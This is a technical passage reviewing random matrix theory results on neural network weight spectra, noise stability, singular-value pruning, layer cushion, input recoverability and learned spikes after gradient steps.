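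If $W$ is a Gaussian matrix, the scores in each row are random with standard deviation about $d$, and the gap between the highest and second highest grows in proportion to $d$. Softmax depends on the exponential of this gap, so it puts all the weight on the highest score and each token copies one arbitrary token, which is the extreme form of entropy collapse. Two tokens can copy the same token, so the resulting matrix is generally not a permutation, although Haris and colleagues call it a random permutation. In a long sequence, about 37% of the tokens are never copied, so the layer drops them. Hayase and colleagues saw the same pattern at $\beta=50$ with 1,000 tokens. The squared singular values clustered at whole numbers, in the proportions expected if they count how many tokens copied each target.

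Noise can change the choice. A score multiplies two noisy tokens, so the clean and the noisy score have a correlation of only $c^2$. Let $s(c)$ be the probability that the highest score stays in the same place. Then

$$s(c)=T\iint\Phi_{c^2}(u,v)^{T-1}f_{c^2}(u,v)\,du\,dv,$$

where $f_{c^2}$ and $\Phi_{c^2}$ are the density and the distribution function of two standard Gaussians with correlation $c^2$. If the choice stays the same, the output has correlation $c$ with the clean output. If it changes, the layer copies an unrelated token and the correlation is zero. The stability is therefore $c\,s(c)\,\|w\|^2$. With two tokens, $s(c)=\tfrac12+\arcsin(c^2)/\pi$, which is 0.80 at $c=0.9$, so the stability is 0.72 instead of 0.90. In a longer sequence more tokens compete for the highest score, and as $c$ goes to zero $s(c)$ falls to $1/T$.

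Simulations of single layers agreed with the formulas for identity and Gaussian weights, but combining such formulas across several layers worked less well. Haris and colleagues combined the formulas for attention with $W=I$ and for ReLU layers, and predicted that stability would level off with depth. In simulations where the columns of $W_V$ had lengths below 1, stability fell to zero. They attribute this to attention changing the distribution of its outputs, which the combined formulas don't account for.

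### Measurements on trained transformers

The theorems assume that the query and key weights are independent of the tokens, so measurements on trained models can test only parts of this account. Haris and colleagues measured how strongly each of 256 tokens influenced the output of the trained language models GPT-2, RoBERTa and Gemma. They found that only five to ten tokens each had at least a tenth of the total influence, and that the first and last tokens mattered most. The count is weaker evidence than it looks, because at most ten tokens can each have a tenth of the total. The measurements also describe whole networks with learned weights, so they don't test the formula for $s(c)$.

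They also followed small transformers during training on a noisy parity task, where the answer depends on whether a few hidden input bits have an odd sum. The transformers' noise stability was high at random initialisation and fell towards that of the target function, which is low. It started to fall well before the error on held-out data did.

Seddik examined GPT-2's token vectors, a table of 50,257 tokens with 768 entries each. Between 10 and 30 singular values lay outside the bulk, which supports a model of a few signals plus noise. The bulk matched a generalised Marchenko–Pastur law with unequal variances, but he had estimated those variances from the same table, so a good fit was expected. Real token vectors therefore have many more signal directions than the single one in his theorems, and the strength of their noise varies by direction.

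## How trained layers differ from random ones

Theorems about random layers assume that the weights are independent of the data, and training breaks that assumption. Training can change both the singular values of a weight matrix and the input directions on which they act. Most studies of trained networks start with the singular values because computing them requires only the weights.

### A random bulk with outliers

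Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022), in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, compared trained weight matrices with their random initial values. They trained their main example, an image classifier with three hidden layers of width 512, on CIFAR-10 until it classified every training image correctly. It then classified about 55% of new images correctly. Before training, the singular values of the matrix leading into the second hidden layer followed the Marchenko–Pastur law. After training, most of them still lay under a Marchenko–Pastur curve with slightly different parameters, but a few larger ones had appeared beyond its upper edge.

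Thamm and colleagues fitted that curve's upper edge and variance to the trained matrix, so good agreement is weak evidence of randomness. They therefore added two tests that have nothing to fit. One uses the spacing between neighbouring singular values. In a random matrix these values repel each other and are rarely very close together. Once they are rescaled so that the average spacing is 1, a spacing $s$ has the density

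$$\frac{\pi s}{2}\,e^{-\pi s^2/4},$$

whereas unrelated values would have the density $e^{-s}$. Thamm and colleagues examined 22 weight matrices from eight networks. Three of these were AlexNet, VGG16 and VGG19, large classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures how far observed values stray from a predicted distribution, rejected the random-matrix prediction for none of the 22. The p-values ran from 0.16 to 0.99.

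The other test concerns the singular vectors, whose entries in a random matrix behave like draws from a Gaussian. This held for most singular vectors of the trained matrices but usually failed for those with the largest singular values. Thamm and colleagues concluded that most of each matrix is still random after training and that what the network has learned is contained in a few large singular values and their vectors.

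### What the tests miss

The spacing test provides little support for that conclusion. Multiplying a Gaussian matrix by almost any fixed matrix leaves the spacing law unchanged, even when the fixed matrix makes the weights depend on the data, as a whitening matrix does.

Thamm and colleagues also produced a weight matrix that passes every test for randomness even though it has learned something. They rescaled the network's output and loss so that tiny weight changes were enough to fit the data, an approach called lazy training. The resulting classifier labelled 50.4% of new images correctly, compared with 55.2% for the normally trained one. The spectrum of its second hidden layer was almost unchanged, and all of that layer's singular vectors looked random, but restoring the layer's initial weights reduced accuracy to 42.3%.

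The threshold for weak signals explains how eight percentage points can go undetected in the spectrum. In a square matrix whose entries have variance $1/d$, random gains reach up to 2, but a rank-one change that is independent of the starting weights produces an outlier only if its singular value is above 1. A learned direction with half the strength of the largest random gain therefore produces no outlier. When Thamm and colleagues subtracted the lazy network's starting weights from its final ones, the largest singular values of the difference had non-random vectors, which revealed what the network had learned. This method requires the starting weights, which most published models don't include.

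They also describe a case that no such test could detect. Suppose a network learns to imitate a second network of the same architecture with random weights. If it succeeds perfectly, its weights can match the random network's, so they will look random even though all of them were learned.

### Heavy tails

Martin and Mahoney (2018), in *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*, found that only small or old networks, such as the digit classifier LeNet5, have spectra consisting of a bulk with a few outliers. The Marchenko–Pastur law fitted poorly in AlexNet, Inception and nearly every other large network they examined. The eigenvalues of $W^{\mathsf T}W$ trailed off gradually, much like those of a random matrix whose entries come from a heavy-tailed distribution, where very large values are fairly common. In such a spectrum, no particular eigenvalue size separates signal from noise.

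Martin and Mahoney arrange the spectra they saw in a sequence that runs from random-like, through a bulk that bleeds out at its edge, a bulk with spikes and a decaying bulk, to heavy-tailed. They add a pathological phase, rank collapse, in which a few eigenvalues dominate the rest. In a small version of AlexNet, they moved the spectra of the fully connected layers from random-like to heavy-tailed by changing only the batch size, the number of examples used in each training step. As they reduced it from 500 to 2, accuracy on new images also rose. They speculate that all large, well-trained networks have heavy tails.

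Researchers disagree about whether these tails follow a power law. If they do, the number of eigenvalues above $\lambda$ falls as a fixed power of $\lambda$, so its slope on a log-log plot is constant. Thamm and colleagues measured the local slope and tested the fits statistically. They rejected a power law in six of eight layers from four networks, including five of the six fully connected layers they tested in AlexNet and VGG19. In one VGG19 layer, the exponent was about 1 for intermediate eigenvalues and about 2 for the largest. They agree that the tails are heavy but regard a fitted exponent as a heuristic label for a spectrum rather than a property of it.

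How much a layer preserves depends more on how unequal its gains have become than on the exponent. An orthogonal layer with noise of variance 1 keeps 0.347 nats per dimension of an isotropic input. If half of the total squared gain is moved into 5% of the directions, the log-determinant formula gives 0.261 nats, a quarter less. Training that grows outliers would therefore make a layer worse at passing on its inputs if those inputs were isotropic.

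### Can the bulk be removed?

Deleting the bulk is a direct test of whether it is noise. In *Boundary between noise and information applied to filtering neural network weight matrices*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2022) set singular values to zero one at a time, starting with the smallest, and measured accuracy as they went. In one convolutional layer of a small AlexNet, they could delete about 90% of the singular values before accuracy on the training images dropped sharply. In the pretrained AlexNet and VGG19, too, only the largest singular values of the tested layers mattered for accuracy on new images.

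The result was different when the same small network was trained on randomly shuffled labels, which it can only memorise. Accuracy then dropped sharply once more than 30% of the singular values were deleted. The memorised labels were stored mainly in intermediate singular values, whose vectors had passed the test for randomness. Vectors that look random can therefore hold information that the network uses, although in this case the information does not help it classify new inputs.

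That suggested a way to clean up networks trained on partly wrong labels. Staats and colleagues deleted the small and intermediate singular values and also shrank the large ones, because a random bulk pushes outliers upwards. In a square matrix with random gains up to 2, a learned gain $\theta$ above 1 appears as $s=\theta+1/\theta$, so

$$\theta=\tfrac12\left(s+\sqrt{s^2-4}\right).$$

A measured gain of 2.5 thus corresponds to a learned gain of 2. The procedure raised accuracy on new images by up to 6%, with larger gains when more labels were wrong. It did not help networks trained far beyond fitting all the labels, and Staats and colleagues think that signal and noise had mixed throughout the spectrum of these networks. It also did not improve the pretrained VGG19 on new images.

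The evidence so far favours treating the bulk as noise, but Staats, Thamm and Rosenow later found a case where deleting it ruins a network's accuracy. In *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024), they trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with its first two weight matrices frozen at their random starting values. It reached 46% accuracy, compared with 53.5% for the fully trained version. When they deleted singular values that made up 80% of the total in those two matrices, the fully trained network still reached 50%, while the partly frozen one fell to random guessing.

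The frozen matrices contain nothing learned, but later layers have learned to use the input in exactly the form these matrices give it. The fully trained network relies mainly on a few strong directions, so it can do without the rest. A random-looking bulk is therefore dispensable only if later layers don't depend on it, and the matrix's spectrum doesn't show whether they do.

### Small singular values in transformers

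That study mainly examines three language models: BERT, Pythia (the version with 410 million weights), and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). In all three, the query matrices had clear outliers at the upper end of the spectrum. The attention-output matrices, which recombine the results of the attention heads, stayed close to the Marchenko–Pastur law. The ordinary layers between the attention layers contain an up-projection, which widens each token's vector, and a down-projection, which narrows it. In Pythia, both had outliers at the lower end of the spectrum as well as the upper end, with some singular values smaller than a random matrix would have.

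Gains below the random range can exist only if the matrix isn't square, because the gains of a random square matrix reach down to zero. With four outputs per input, the random gains start at 0.5, so a gain of 0.3 means that training has weakened the layer's response in that direction.

To test whether the outliers were related to the data, Staats and colleagues ran text through each model and computed the covariance matrix of the activations entering a layer. For each singular vector of the weights, they recorded the largest overlap with any eigenvector of this matrix. In one up-projection of BERT, the overlap exceeded 0.5 for outliers at both ends of the spectrum and was much lower in between. The activations there have 768 dimensions, so the largest overlap expected by chance is about 0.12. The attention-output matrix of Pythia's tenth block had no outliers and no notable overlap.

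Staats and colleagues followed this change using Pythia's published weights from many stages of training. At the start, the singular directions did not overlap with the data. After 1,000 training steps, the directions with large singular values had begun to line up with the data in every type of matrix, although the attention-output matrix later lost this overlap. The directions with the smallest singular values lined up only in the later stages.

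They then deleted one tenth of the singular values at a time, in all matrices of a given type, and measured perplexity, or how badly the model predicts the next token, on a collection of books. Deleting the largest tenth always did the most damage. But in Pythia's up- and down-projections, deleting the smallest tenth did more damage than deleting an intermediate tenth. A conventional compression method, which discards the smallest singular values first, would therefore discard values in these matrices that matter more than some it keeps.

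In BERT, the effect of deleting the smallest tenth of the singular values depended on whether Staats and colleagues did it before or after fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower task. When they deleted the values first and then fine-tuned the model to answer yes-or-no questions, the final accuracy was within the spread of five repeated runs. When they fine-tuned first, accuracy fell steeply. In that case, according to the 2025 conference version of *Small Singular Values Matter*, the smallest tenth can be the third most influential of the ten. Staats and colleagues suggest that deleting small singular values might also undo a model's alignment training, but they did not test this.

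A direction with a small gain can matter a lot if the input varies widely along it. Deleting a gain $s$ removes a signal with variance $s^2v$ from the output, where $v$ is the variance of the input along that direction. With $s=0.1$ and $v=100$, this is as large as the contribution of a gain of 1 along a direction with variance 1. The overlaps show that the small singular values belong to directions that are special in the data, but not whether the activations vary a lot or a little along them, because the measure takes the best match among all the eigenvectors.

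### The same gains in different directions

A small example shows how much depends on the match between gains and data. A layer has two inputs, which vary independently with variances 4 and 0.01. Its squared gains are also 4 and 0.01, and the layer noise has variance 1. If the larger gain acts on the input that varies more, the output carries

$$\tfrac12\ln(1+4\cdot4)+\tfrac12\ln(1+0.01\cdot0.01)=1.42\ \text{nats}.$$

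If the gains are swapped, it carries $2\times\tfrac12\ln(1+4\cdot0.01)=0.04$ nats. Turning the gain directions by 45 degrees gives a value in between.

| Gain directions | Information (nats) | Reconstruction error (share of input variance) |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the input | 1.42 | 6% |
| Turned by 45° | 1.10 | 12% |
| Swapped | 0.04 | 96% |

All three layers have identical singular values, so they cannot be told apart by their spectra. Averaged over all orientations, the information is 0.95 nats. Random initialisation gives this kind of average, and a single draw of a large layer comes close to it. Training can move the information above or below this average.

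### Layer cushion

In *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018) introduced a measure of this match for individual inputs. They wanted to explain why networks with far more weights than training examples still work on new data. They reasoned that if the later layers damp small errors, a much simpler approximation can replace a layer without changing the network's answers, and a simpler network has less room to overfit.

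They add to an input $x$ a Gaussian noise vector whose entries each have standard deviation $\|x\|$, and compare the change in the output with the output itself. Noise has no preferred direction, so on average the layer multiplies its variance by the sum of all the squared gains. The ratio, which they call noise sensitivity, is therefore exactly

$$\psi(x)=\frac{\left(\sum_i s_i^2\right)\|x\|^2}{\|Wx\|^2}.$$

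Before the layer, the noise-to-signal ratio is $d$, because each of the $d$ noise entries is as large as the whole of $x$. The layer therefore multiplies the ratio by $\psi/d$. For a large Gaussian matrix, $\|Wx\|^2$ is close to $\|x\|^2\sum_i s_i^2/d$ for any $x$ chosen independently of the weights, so this factor is close to 1. In the example above, an input along the direction with squared gain 4 has $\psi=4.01/4\approx1$, which halves the ratio. An input along the other direction has $\psi=401$, which multiplies the ratio by about 200.

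The noise sensitivity can't fall below the stable rank of $W$, which is the sum of the squared gains divided by the largest one. Strong damping thus needs a few large gains as well as inputs that point along them. The layer cushion $\mu$ is the largest number for which

$$\mu\,\Big(\sum_i s_i^2\Big)^{1/2}\|x\|\le\|Wx\|$$

holds for every input $x$ that the training examples produce at this layer. It follows that $1/\mu^2$ is the noise sensitivity of the worst of these inputs.

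Arora and colleagues trained VGG-19 on CIFAR-10 to 92% accuracy on new images. They injected Gaussian noise at one layer at a time, with a length 10% of that of the layer's input, and the relative error shrank rapidly as the noise travelled up the network. They ran this test only on the trained network. To compare trained weights with random ones, they measured the cushion for each image and found that training increased it greatly, especially from the eighth layer upwards. By the formula above, trained layers with larger cushions damp Gaussian noise more than random layers do.

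The alignment seems to depend on there being a rule to learn, not just on training. AlexNet was trained on CIFAR-10 twice, once with the true labels and once with shuffled ones. Both versions fitted all the training examples, but the one trained on true labels had larger cushions and reached 77% accuracy on new images, compared with 10% for the other.

The cushion is a flawed measure of what a layer preserves because it compares noise with the whole length of the input, while images are told apart by the differences between their inputs. After a ReLU all activations are zero or positive, so the inputs to the next layer share a large component. A layer that transmitted this component strongly and little else would have a large cushion, but its outputs for different images would be nearly the same. Damping noise also adds no information, because the layer shrinks any signal that lies in the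 same directions as the damped noise.

### Trained filters against random ones

Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, directly measured how much of its input a trained layer preserves. They studied convolutional layers, which apply the same weights at every position of an image. At each position, the layer takes a small square patch, with several numbers per pixel, and outputs $m$ numbers. If $x$ is the list of the $d$ numbers in the patch, this is an ordinary layer $\varphi(Wx)$, and each row of $W$ is called a filter.

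At every layer, they took one patch from each of 40,000 images and computed the layer's outputs, including batch normalisation where the network has it. They then found the best linear reconstruction of the patches from these outputs and tested it on 8,000 other images. Their score, recoverability, is the share of the patches' variance that the reconstruction recovers (1 minus the error as a share of that variance). They tested 13 models: nine networks trained on ImageNet, plus VGG16 and ResNet18, each trained separately on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

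The experiment replaced each layer's trained filters with random ones and repeated the measurement on the same patches. The earlier layers stayed trained, so the difference comes from the layer's own weights. A third set of filters, trained only for reconstruction, preserved more than both in nearly every layer, so neither classification training nor random initialisation preserves as much as a layer's width allows.

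The structure of a layer's input affects recovery more than its filters do. In seven of the nine ImageNet networks, the reconstruction recovered nearly all of the variance at the first layer, but only 10% to 40% at the deepest layer that reads more than one pixel. The best predictor of recovery across networks was the number of principal directions that hold 98% of the patches' variance, divided by the width $m$. Four layers of ResNet50 all have $d=1{,}152$ and $m=128$, but they recover 0.52, 0.85, 0.52 and 0.38 of the variance. Their ratios are 6.9, 3.5, 6.8 and 7.6, so recovery is highest in the layer whose patches vary in the fewest directions. The last layer of VGG16 recovers 0.98 of its input when the network was trained on CIFAR-10 and 0.75 when it was trained on CIFAR-100. But the average gap between the two versions over all layers is nearly the same for trained and random filters,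 at 0.124 and 0.123, which suggests that it comes from the inputs that the earlier layers produce.

### Copying one property at a time

Trained filters recovered less than random ones in 10 of the 13 models. To find out why, Spiridonov and colleagues gave random filters one property of the trained ones at a time. In the first control they combined the trained singular vectors with the singular values of a random matrix, and in the second they combined the trained singular values with random singular vectors. In the third they left the weights random but shifted each output so that it was active as often as in the trained network. The table gives the change in recoverability relative to fully random filters, averaged over layers.

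| Model | Trained filters | Trained singular vectors only | Trained spectrum only | Trained activity only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | −0.103 | −0.021 | −0.020 | −0.089 |
| GoogLeNet | −0.043 | +0.019 | −0.017 | −0.044 |
| VGG16 | −0.029 | +0.029 | −0.025 | −0.068 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | −0.025 | −0.007 | −0.001 | −0.008 |
| DenseNet121 | −0.010 | +0.035 | −0.010 | −0.037 |
| SqueezeNet 1.1 | −0.006 | +0.024 | −0.017 | −0.027 |
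| ResNet50 | −0.003 | +0.035 | −0.021 | −0.022 |
| MobileNetV2 | −0.002 | +0.006 | −0.001 | −0.009 |
| ResNet18 | +0.006 | +0.045 | −0.011 | −0.030 |
| VGG16 (CIFAR-10) | −0.011 | +0.049 | −0.031 | −0.049 |
| VGG16 (CIFAR-100) | −0.012 | +0.071 | −0.039 | −0.069 |
| ResNet18 (CIFAR-10) | +0.039 | +0.079 | −0.018 | −0.031 |
| ResNet18 (CIFAR-100) | +0.035 | +0.083 | −0.019 | −0.039 |

Spiridonov and colleagues treat differences below about 0.01 as too small to interpret, because a more powerful decoder can shift the results by that much. By this standard, trained filters are worse in six of the 13 models rather than 10, better in two, and not clearly different in five. Averages also hide large opposite effects. In SqueezeNet, the trained filters recover 0.167 more than random ones in layers that reduce the number of values per pixel, and 0.130 less in layers that read several pixels at once.

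The singular vectors and the spectrum have more consistent effects when considered separately. Copying the trained singular vectors raised recoverability in 11 of the 13 models, and copying the trained spectrum lowered it in all 13, though by a negligible 0.001 in two of them. In ResNet50 the two effects nearly cancel, so the net difference is only −0.003 even though training changed the layers.

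The theory of random layers explains the signs of all the effects except the improvement from the trained singular vectors. With no activation function and no noise, the best linear reconstruction depends only on which input directions the filters span, so the spectrum doesn't matter. However, the nonlinear remainder of the activation function acts like layer noise, and with layer noise, unequal gains increase the reconstruction error. Trained spectra are more unequal than random ones. Activity matters because it changes the linear share. A ReLU that is active for half of its inputs has a linear share of 0.73, but if a shift leaves it active for only 16%, the share falls to 0.37. A theory of random weights can't predict the improvement from the trained singular vectors, because it requires filters aligned with directions in which the patches vary strongly. When Spiridonov and colleagues combined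 the trained vectors with equal gains instead of random gains, the effects followed the same pattern from layer to layer.

No single property explained the difference between trained and random filters in every network. Under a rule fixed in advance, a control counted as an explanation if it removed at least half of the summed squared difference over a model's layers. A control met this threshold in five of the nine ImageNet networks. The property was activity in AlexNet and SqueezeNet, the singular vectors in MobileNetV2, and the scale and shift of the batch normalisation in DenseNet121 and EfficientNet-B0. With eight candidates per network, some successes could be due to chance, and changing one property at a time can't show how the properties interact.

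### When information and reconstruction disagree

Recoverability measures reconstruction error, and a layer that does well on it can still preserve little information. Spiridonov and colleagues checked this in four layers of ResNet18. They replaced the patches with Gaussian vectors of the same covariance, dropped the activation function and added layer noise, which makes the log-determinant formula for the information exact. They also scaled the filters so that trained and random ones had the same total output variance.

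The trained filters carried less information than the random ones at every noise level in all three layers after the first. In the second layer, for example, with noise at a thousandth of the output variance, the trained filters carried 206 bits and the random ones 261. But in two of the three layers, the trained filters gave better reconstructions when the noise was low.

Suppose the input has three independent directions with variances 10, 1 and 1, and the layer noise has variance 0.01. One layer transmits only the strong direction, with a squared gain of 1. Another transmits only the two weak directions, each with a squared gain of 5, so the two layers have the same total output variance.

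| | Strong direction only | Two weak directions |
|---|---|---|
| Information (nats) | 3.5 | 6.2 |
| Share of variance recovered | 0.83 | 0.17 |

The information preserved about a direction depends on how large its signal is relative to the noise, not on how large the direction was in the input. When noise is low, even faint directions contribute several nats each. Random filters respond a little to every direction, including the many faint ones, while trained filters can concentrate on the strong ones. Which set preserves more depends on whether the faint directions matter, and they may well not matter for a classifier.

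The two measures ranked trained and random filters in opposite order in 6 of 16 comparisons. The sample is effectively four layers, because results at the four noise levels within a layer are closely related.

The linear decoder is another limitation. In layers with far more varying directions than outputs, more powerful decoders kept recovering more, so the published values are lower bounds. Spiridonov and colleagues set two quality criteria for their decoders in advance, and the decoders met neither. The comparison between trained and random filters was more robust. The difference kept the same sign in 18 of 20 layers when they switched from the linear decoder to the most powerful one.

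Another test of the method used 3×3 patches of black-and-white images. These patches can take only 512 values, so the remaining uncertainty could be computed exactly even with an activation function. The test compared layers trained on a labelling task with random layers of the same kind. The linear decoder's results matched the true information on which layer was better in 68% of the pairs, and the best possible decoder's results matched it in 90%.

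## Exact results for weights that have learned something

Exact results are still possible after training if the layer has learned only a small addition to a random matrix, or if its weights are still random draws from a distribution that training has reshaped. Another approach predicts a trained network's performance from the spectra at random initialisation, without using the learned weights.

### The first gradient steps add one direction

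Take a network with one hidden layer and a single output,

$$f(x)=\frac1{\sqrt m}\sum_{i=1}^m a_i\,\varphi(w_i\cdot x),$$

where $w_i$ is row $i$ of the weight matrix $W$. The entries of $W$ start with variance $1/d$ and the $a_i$ with variance $1/m$. The inputs are Gaussian with variance 1 in every coordinate. Each label is a function of a single direction $\beta$ of the input, a unit vector, plus label noise of variance $\sigma_y^2$. The activation function and the target function both have mean 0 and variance 1, and their linear shares are $b^2$ and $b_*^2$.

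Gradient descent on the squared error, with the $a_i$ fixed, moves $w_i$ in proportion to

$$\frac{a_i}{N}\sum_{n=1}^N\bigl(y_n-f(x_n)\bigr)\,\varphi'(w_i\cdot x_n)\,x_n .$$

Two simplifications reduce this to something tractable. The network's outputs are of order $1/\sqrt m$ at the start, so the error $y_n-f(x_n)$ is almost exactly $y_n$. The slope $\varphi'$ varies from neuron to neuron and from example to example, but in 2022 Jimmy Ba and colleagues showed that one can replace it by its average $b$ and still get the change in $W$ approximately right. What remains is $a_i$ times a vector that is the same for every neuron, so the change has rank one:

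$$W\approx W_0+\eta b\,a\hat\beta^{\mathsf T},\qquad \hat\beta=\frac1N\sum_n y_nx_n .$$

Here $\eta$ is the total learning rate over all steps, in units that include a factor of $\sqrt m$. The steps add up because the outputs stay near zero, which keeps the gradient nearly the same from step to step. The vector $\hat\beta$ is a crude estimate of $\beta$. Its average is $b_*\beta$, and with a limited number of examples it also has a random part.

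The strength $\theta$ of the learned part is its singular value,

$$\theta=\eta b\sqrt{b_*^2+\frac dN(1+\sigma_y^2)} .$$

Each weight vector has length about 1 and moves by about $\theta/\sqrt m$, or 3% for $\theta=1$ and $m=1{,}000$. But all the moves are along the same line, so together they can produce an outlier in the spectrum of $W$.

### When the learned direction appears in the outputs

In Theorem 5, Wang and colleagues pass a fresh set of $N$ examples through the updated layer and determine whether the Gram matrix of the outputs has a spike, and how well the spike's eigenvector matches the new labels. The learned direction has to exceed two thresholds.

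It must first stand out in the weights, which requires $\theta>(m/d)^{1/4}$. This is the threshold for weak signals in data, with the $m$ weight vectors in the role of the examples. The finite number of examples can still hide the spike. As with random layers, it survives if

$$\frac mN\,B<1,$$

where $B$ is the same average as before, now computed from the spectrum of $WW^{\mathsf T}$. For a random layer, the width had to be large enough compared with the number of examples. Here the number of examples has to be large enough compared with the width.

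For a square linear layer, a linear target and no label noise, the theorem reduces to a short formula for the squared overlap between the leading eigenvector and the labels:

$$S\left(1-\frac1{\theta^2}-\frac{2m}{N\theta^4}\right),\qquad S=\frac1{1+d/N},$$

where $S$ is the share of $\hat\beta$'s squared length that points along $\beta$. If the bracket is negative, there is no spike and the overlap is zero.

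| Total learning rate $\eta$ | Overlap, $N=d$ | Overlap, $N=4d$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.73 |

The spike appears at a learning rate of about 1 in both columns, since the random part of $\hat\beta$ also adds to $\theta$. With $N=d$, half of what the layer has learned is noise, and the overlap can't exceed 0.5 at any learning rate. For a nonlinear target without label noise, the overlap can't exceed $S\,b_*^2$, because the layer learns only the linear part of the target in these early steps. It therefore learns nothing about a target such as the absolute value of $\beta\cdot x$.

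The square random layer in this example already preserves all information about the input, so the gradient steps only make $\beta\cdot x$ the most prominent direction in the outputs, without adding information about it.

Wang and colleagues checked the position of the spike in a network with 1,600 inputs, width 2,400 and 2,000 examples. The activation function and the target were both the error function, and $\eta$ was 2. One outlier appeared where the theorem predicts, but this test was far from the transition, since the formula above gives $\theta$ of at least 2.5 against a threshold of 1.11. They also measured the overlap over ten runs at different sample sizes and numbers of steps, in networks with 2,048 inputs and width 1,024, and it followed the predicted curves, including the threshold. The target in these runs was the softplus function, a smoothed ReLU that curves upwards everywhere.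 The theorem excludes such targets, so the result may hold more widely than the proof.

### A step large enough to change every neuron

If the learning rate is larger by a further factor of about $\sqrt d$, each weight vector moves by an amount comparable to its own length, to $w_i+u_i\beta$, where $u_i$ is proportional to $a_i$ and does not shrink as the network grows. In *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Spectrum of Learned Features*, Dandi, Pesce and colleagues (2024) proved that after a single step of this size, the weights are close to random weights plus this one learned part if the number of examples used for the step grows faster than $d$. If the number is proportional to $d$, the bulk also acquires structure.

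Neuron $i$ now computes $\varphi(w_i\cdot x+u_is)$, where $s=\beta\cdot x$ determines the label. The term $u_is$ is as large as the random term $w_i\cdot x$, and it shifts the neuron to a different part of its activation curve for each example. Ordinary Gaussian equivalence fails because the average output of a group of neurons with the same $u_i$ is a nonlinear function of $s$. To restore the equivalence, Dandi and colleagues fix $s$, replace the remaining randomness with a linear model, and then average over $s$. This gives the limiting spectrum of the outputs and the exact test error of a readout trained on fresh examples.

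Learning one direction changes the whole spectrum of the outputs. In an example from Dandi and colleagues, with ReLU neurons and a sine function as the target, the bulk becomes wider and has a longer tail than at initialisation, and a few eigenvalues grow in proportion to $d$. Results for learning rates between the two regimes may partly explain this. Moniri and colleagues showed in 2023 that a learning rate growing like $d^{0.5}$ to $d^{0.75}$ adds one spike to the outputs, an exponent from 0.75 to 0.83 adds two, and an exponent from 0.83 to 0.875 adds three. The number of spikes grows without limit as the exponent approaches 1, and Dandi and colleagues suggest that some of them merge with the old bulk.

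The functions the layer can represent after the step depend on how varied the $a_i$ are. If they are all equal and $\varphi$ is the error function, the average output is a single S-shaped function of $s$. Two different values allow functions that rise and fall. In an experiment with ReLU neurons and a tanh target, the test error dropped markedly when the $a_i$ took two or four values instead of one. Simulations at width 2,048 agreed with the theory, although its proof assumes an odd activation function and the ReLU is not odd.

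### What many steps change

Both results apply to the very beginning of training. Wang and colleagues keep the number of steps fixed as the network grows, and the network's outputs are still close to zero when their analysis ends. Dandi and colleagues analyse a single step on Gaussian data. Later in training, the network starts to fit its labels, the gradient changes direction, and the bulk no longer matches the one at initialisation.

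Park, Bocchi and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics*, calculate this last effect in a simple case. A linear layer $W$ learns to copy a rank-one matrix $uv^{\mathsf T}$ of strength 1 from unlimited Gaussian data. With step size $\varepsilon$, the weights after $t$ steps are

$$W_t=(1-\varepsilon)^t\,W_0+\bigl[1-(1-\varepsilon)^t\bigr]\,uv^{\mathsf T}.$$

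The learned part grows while the random part shrinks. For a square layer whose weights start with variance $1/d$, an outlier appears once $(1-\varepsilon)^t$ falls below ½. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ this happens at the seventh step, when the learned part has strength 0.52 and the random gains have shrunk to 48% of their initial size. No outlier would appear if the random part kept its initial size, because the learned strength would then have to exceed 1, and it only approaches 1.

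An "initial weights plus a spike" model would therefore be wrong here, even though the task and the learned part both have rank one. Park and colleagues report that simulations with nonlinear networks and real data support the same general picture, but the closed formula is for the linear layer.

### Random weights with a learned covariance

In Wang and colleagues' network the $a_i$ are independent Gaussian numbers, so after the first steps the rows of $W$ are still independent Gaussian vectors. Only their covariance has changed, from $I/d$ to $I/d$ plus a rank-one term along $\hat\beta$. This suggests a more general model, in which training can change the covariance in every direction but the rows stay random.

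Guth, Ménard and colleagues (2023), in *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes*, build such a model for deep networks. Each weight matrix has the form

$$W=G\,C^{1/2},$$

where $G$ has independent Gaussian entries and the $d\times d$ matrix $C$ holds everything the layer has learned. The difficulty is how one layer depends on the one before. Two networks trained from different starting weights have different neurons, but if they are wide, the Gram matrices of their outputs are nearly the same. Sets of outputs with the same Gram matrix differ only by a rotation. Guth and colleagues assume that the next layer's covariance rotates with the outputs it receives, and that its rows are otherwise independent of one another. They prove that all networks sampled from this "rainbow" model compute the same function in the limit of large widths, so the randomness in $G$ no longer matters.

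For a linear layer of this form, the earlier formula for inputs with unequal variances still holds, because applying $GC^{1/2}$ to inputs with covariance $T$ is the same as applying $G$ to inputs with covariance $C^{1/2}TC^{1/2}$, and $G$ is independent of both. The formula therefore gives the exact benefit of a learned covariance. The table below uses the square layer from the comparison with whitening, with layer noise of variance 1 and input variances of 1.8 and 0.2. The weight variances are in units of $1/d$ and have the same average in each row.

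| Weight variance, strong and weak input directions | Information per dimension (nats) | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 (random initialisation) | 0.264 | 0.497 |
| 1.8 and 0.2 | 0.330 | 0.388 |
| 0.2 and 1.8 | 0.138 | 0.781 |

The matrices in the last two rows have the same limiting spectrum and differ only in how $C$ lines up with $T$.

Trained networks seem to be closer to the second row of the table. In a seven-layer image classifier, Guth and colleagues compared the principal directions of each layer's weight covariance with those of the layer's input, which one can compute without labels. The input's leading directions captured almost as much of the weight variance as the best possible choice of directions. The match was better in early layers than in late ones, where the labels matter more.

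### Which trained networks the rainbow model reproduces

The most demanding test of the model is to replace a trained network's weights with new ones drawn from the estimated covariances and see whether the network still works. Guth and colleagues did this with scattering networks trained on CIFAR-10. The filters that scan the image in these networks are fixed wavelets, and training only adjusts how each layer mixes the channels, the separate numbers it holds for every position. At the largest width they tried, the trained network classified 92% of new images correctly. The network with resampled weights reached 85%, and 89% after they retrained its last layer.

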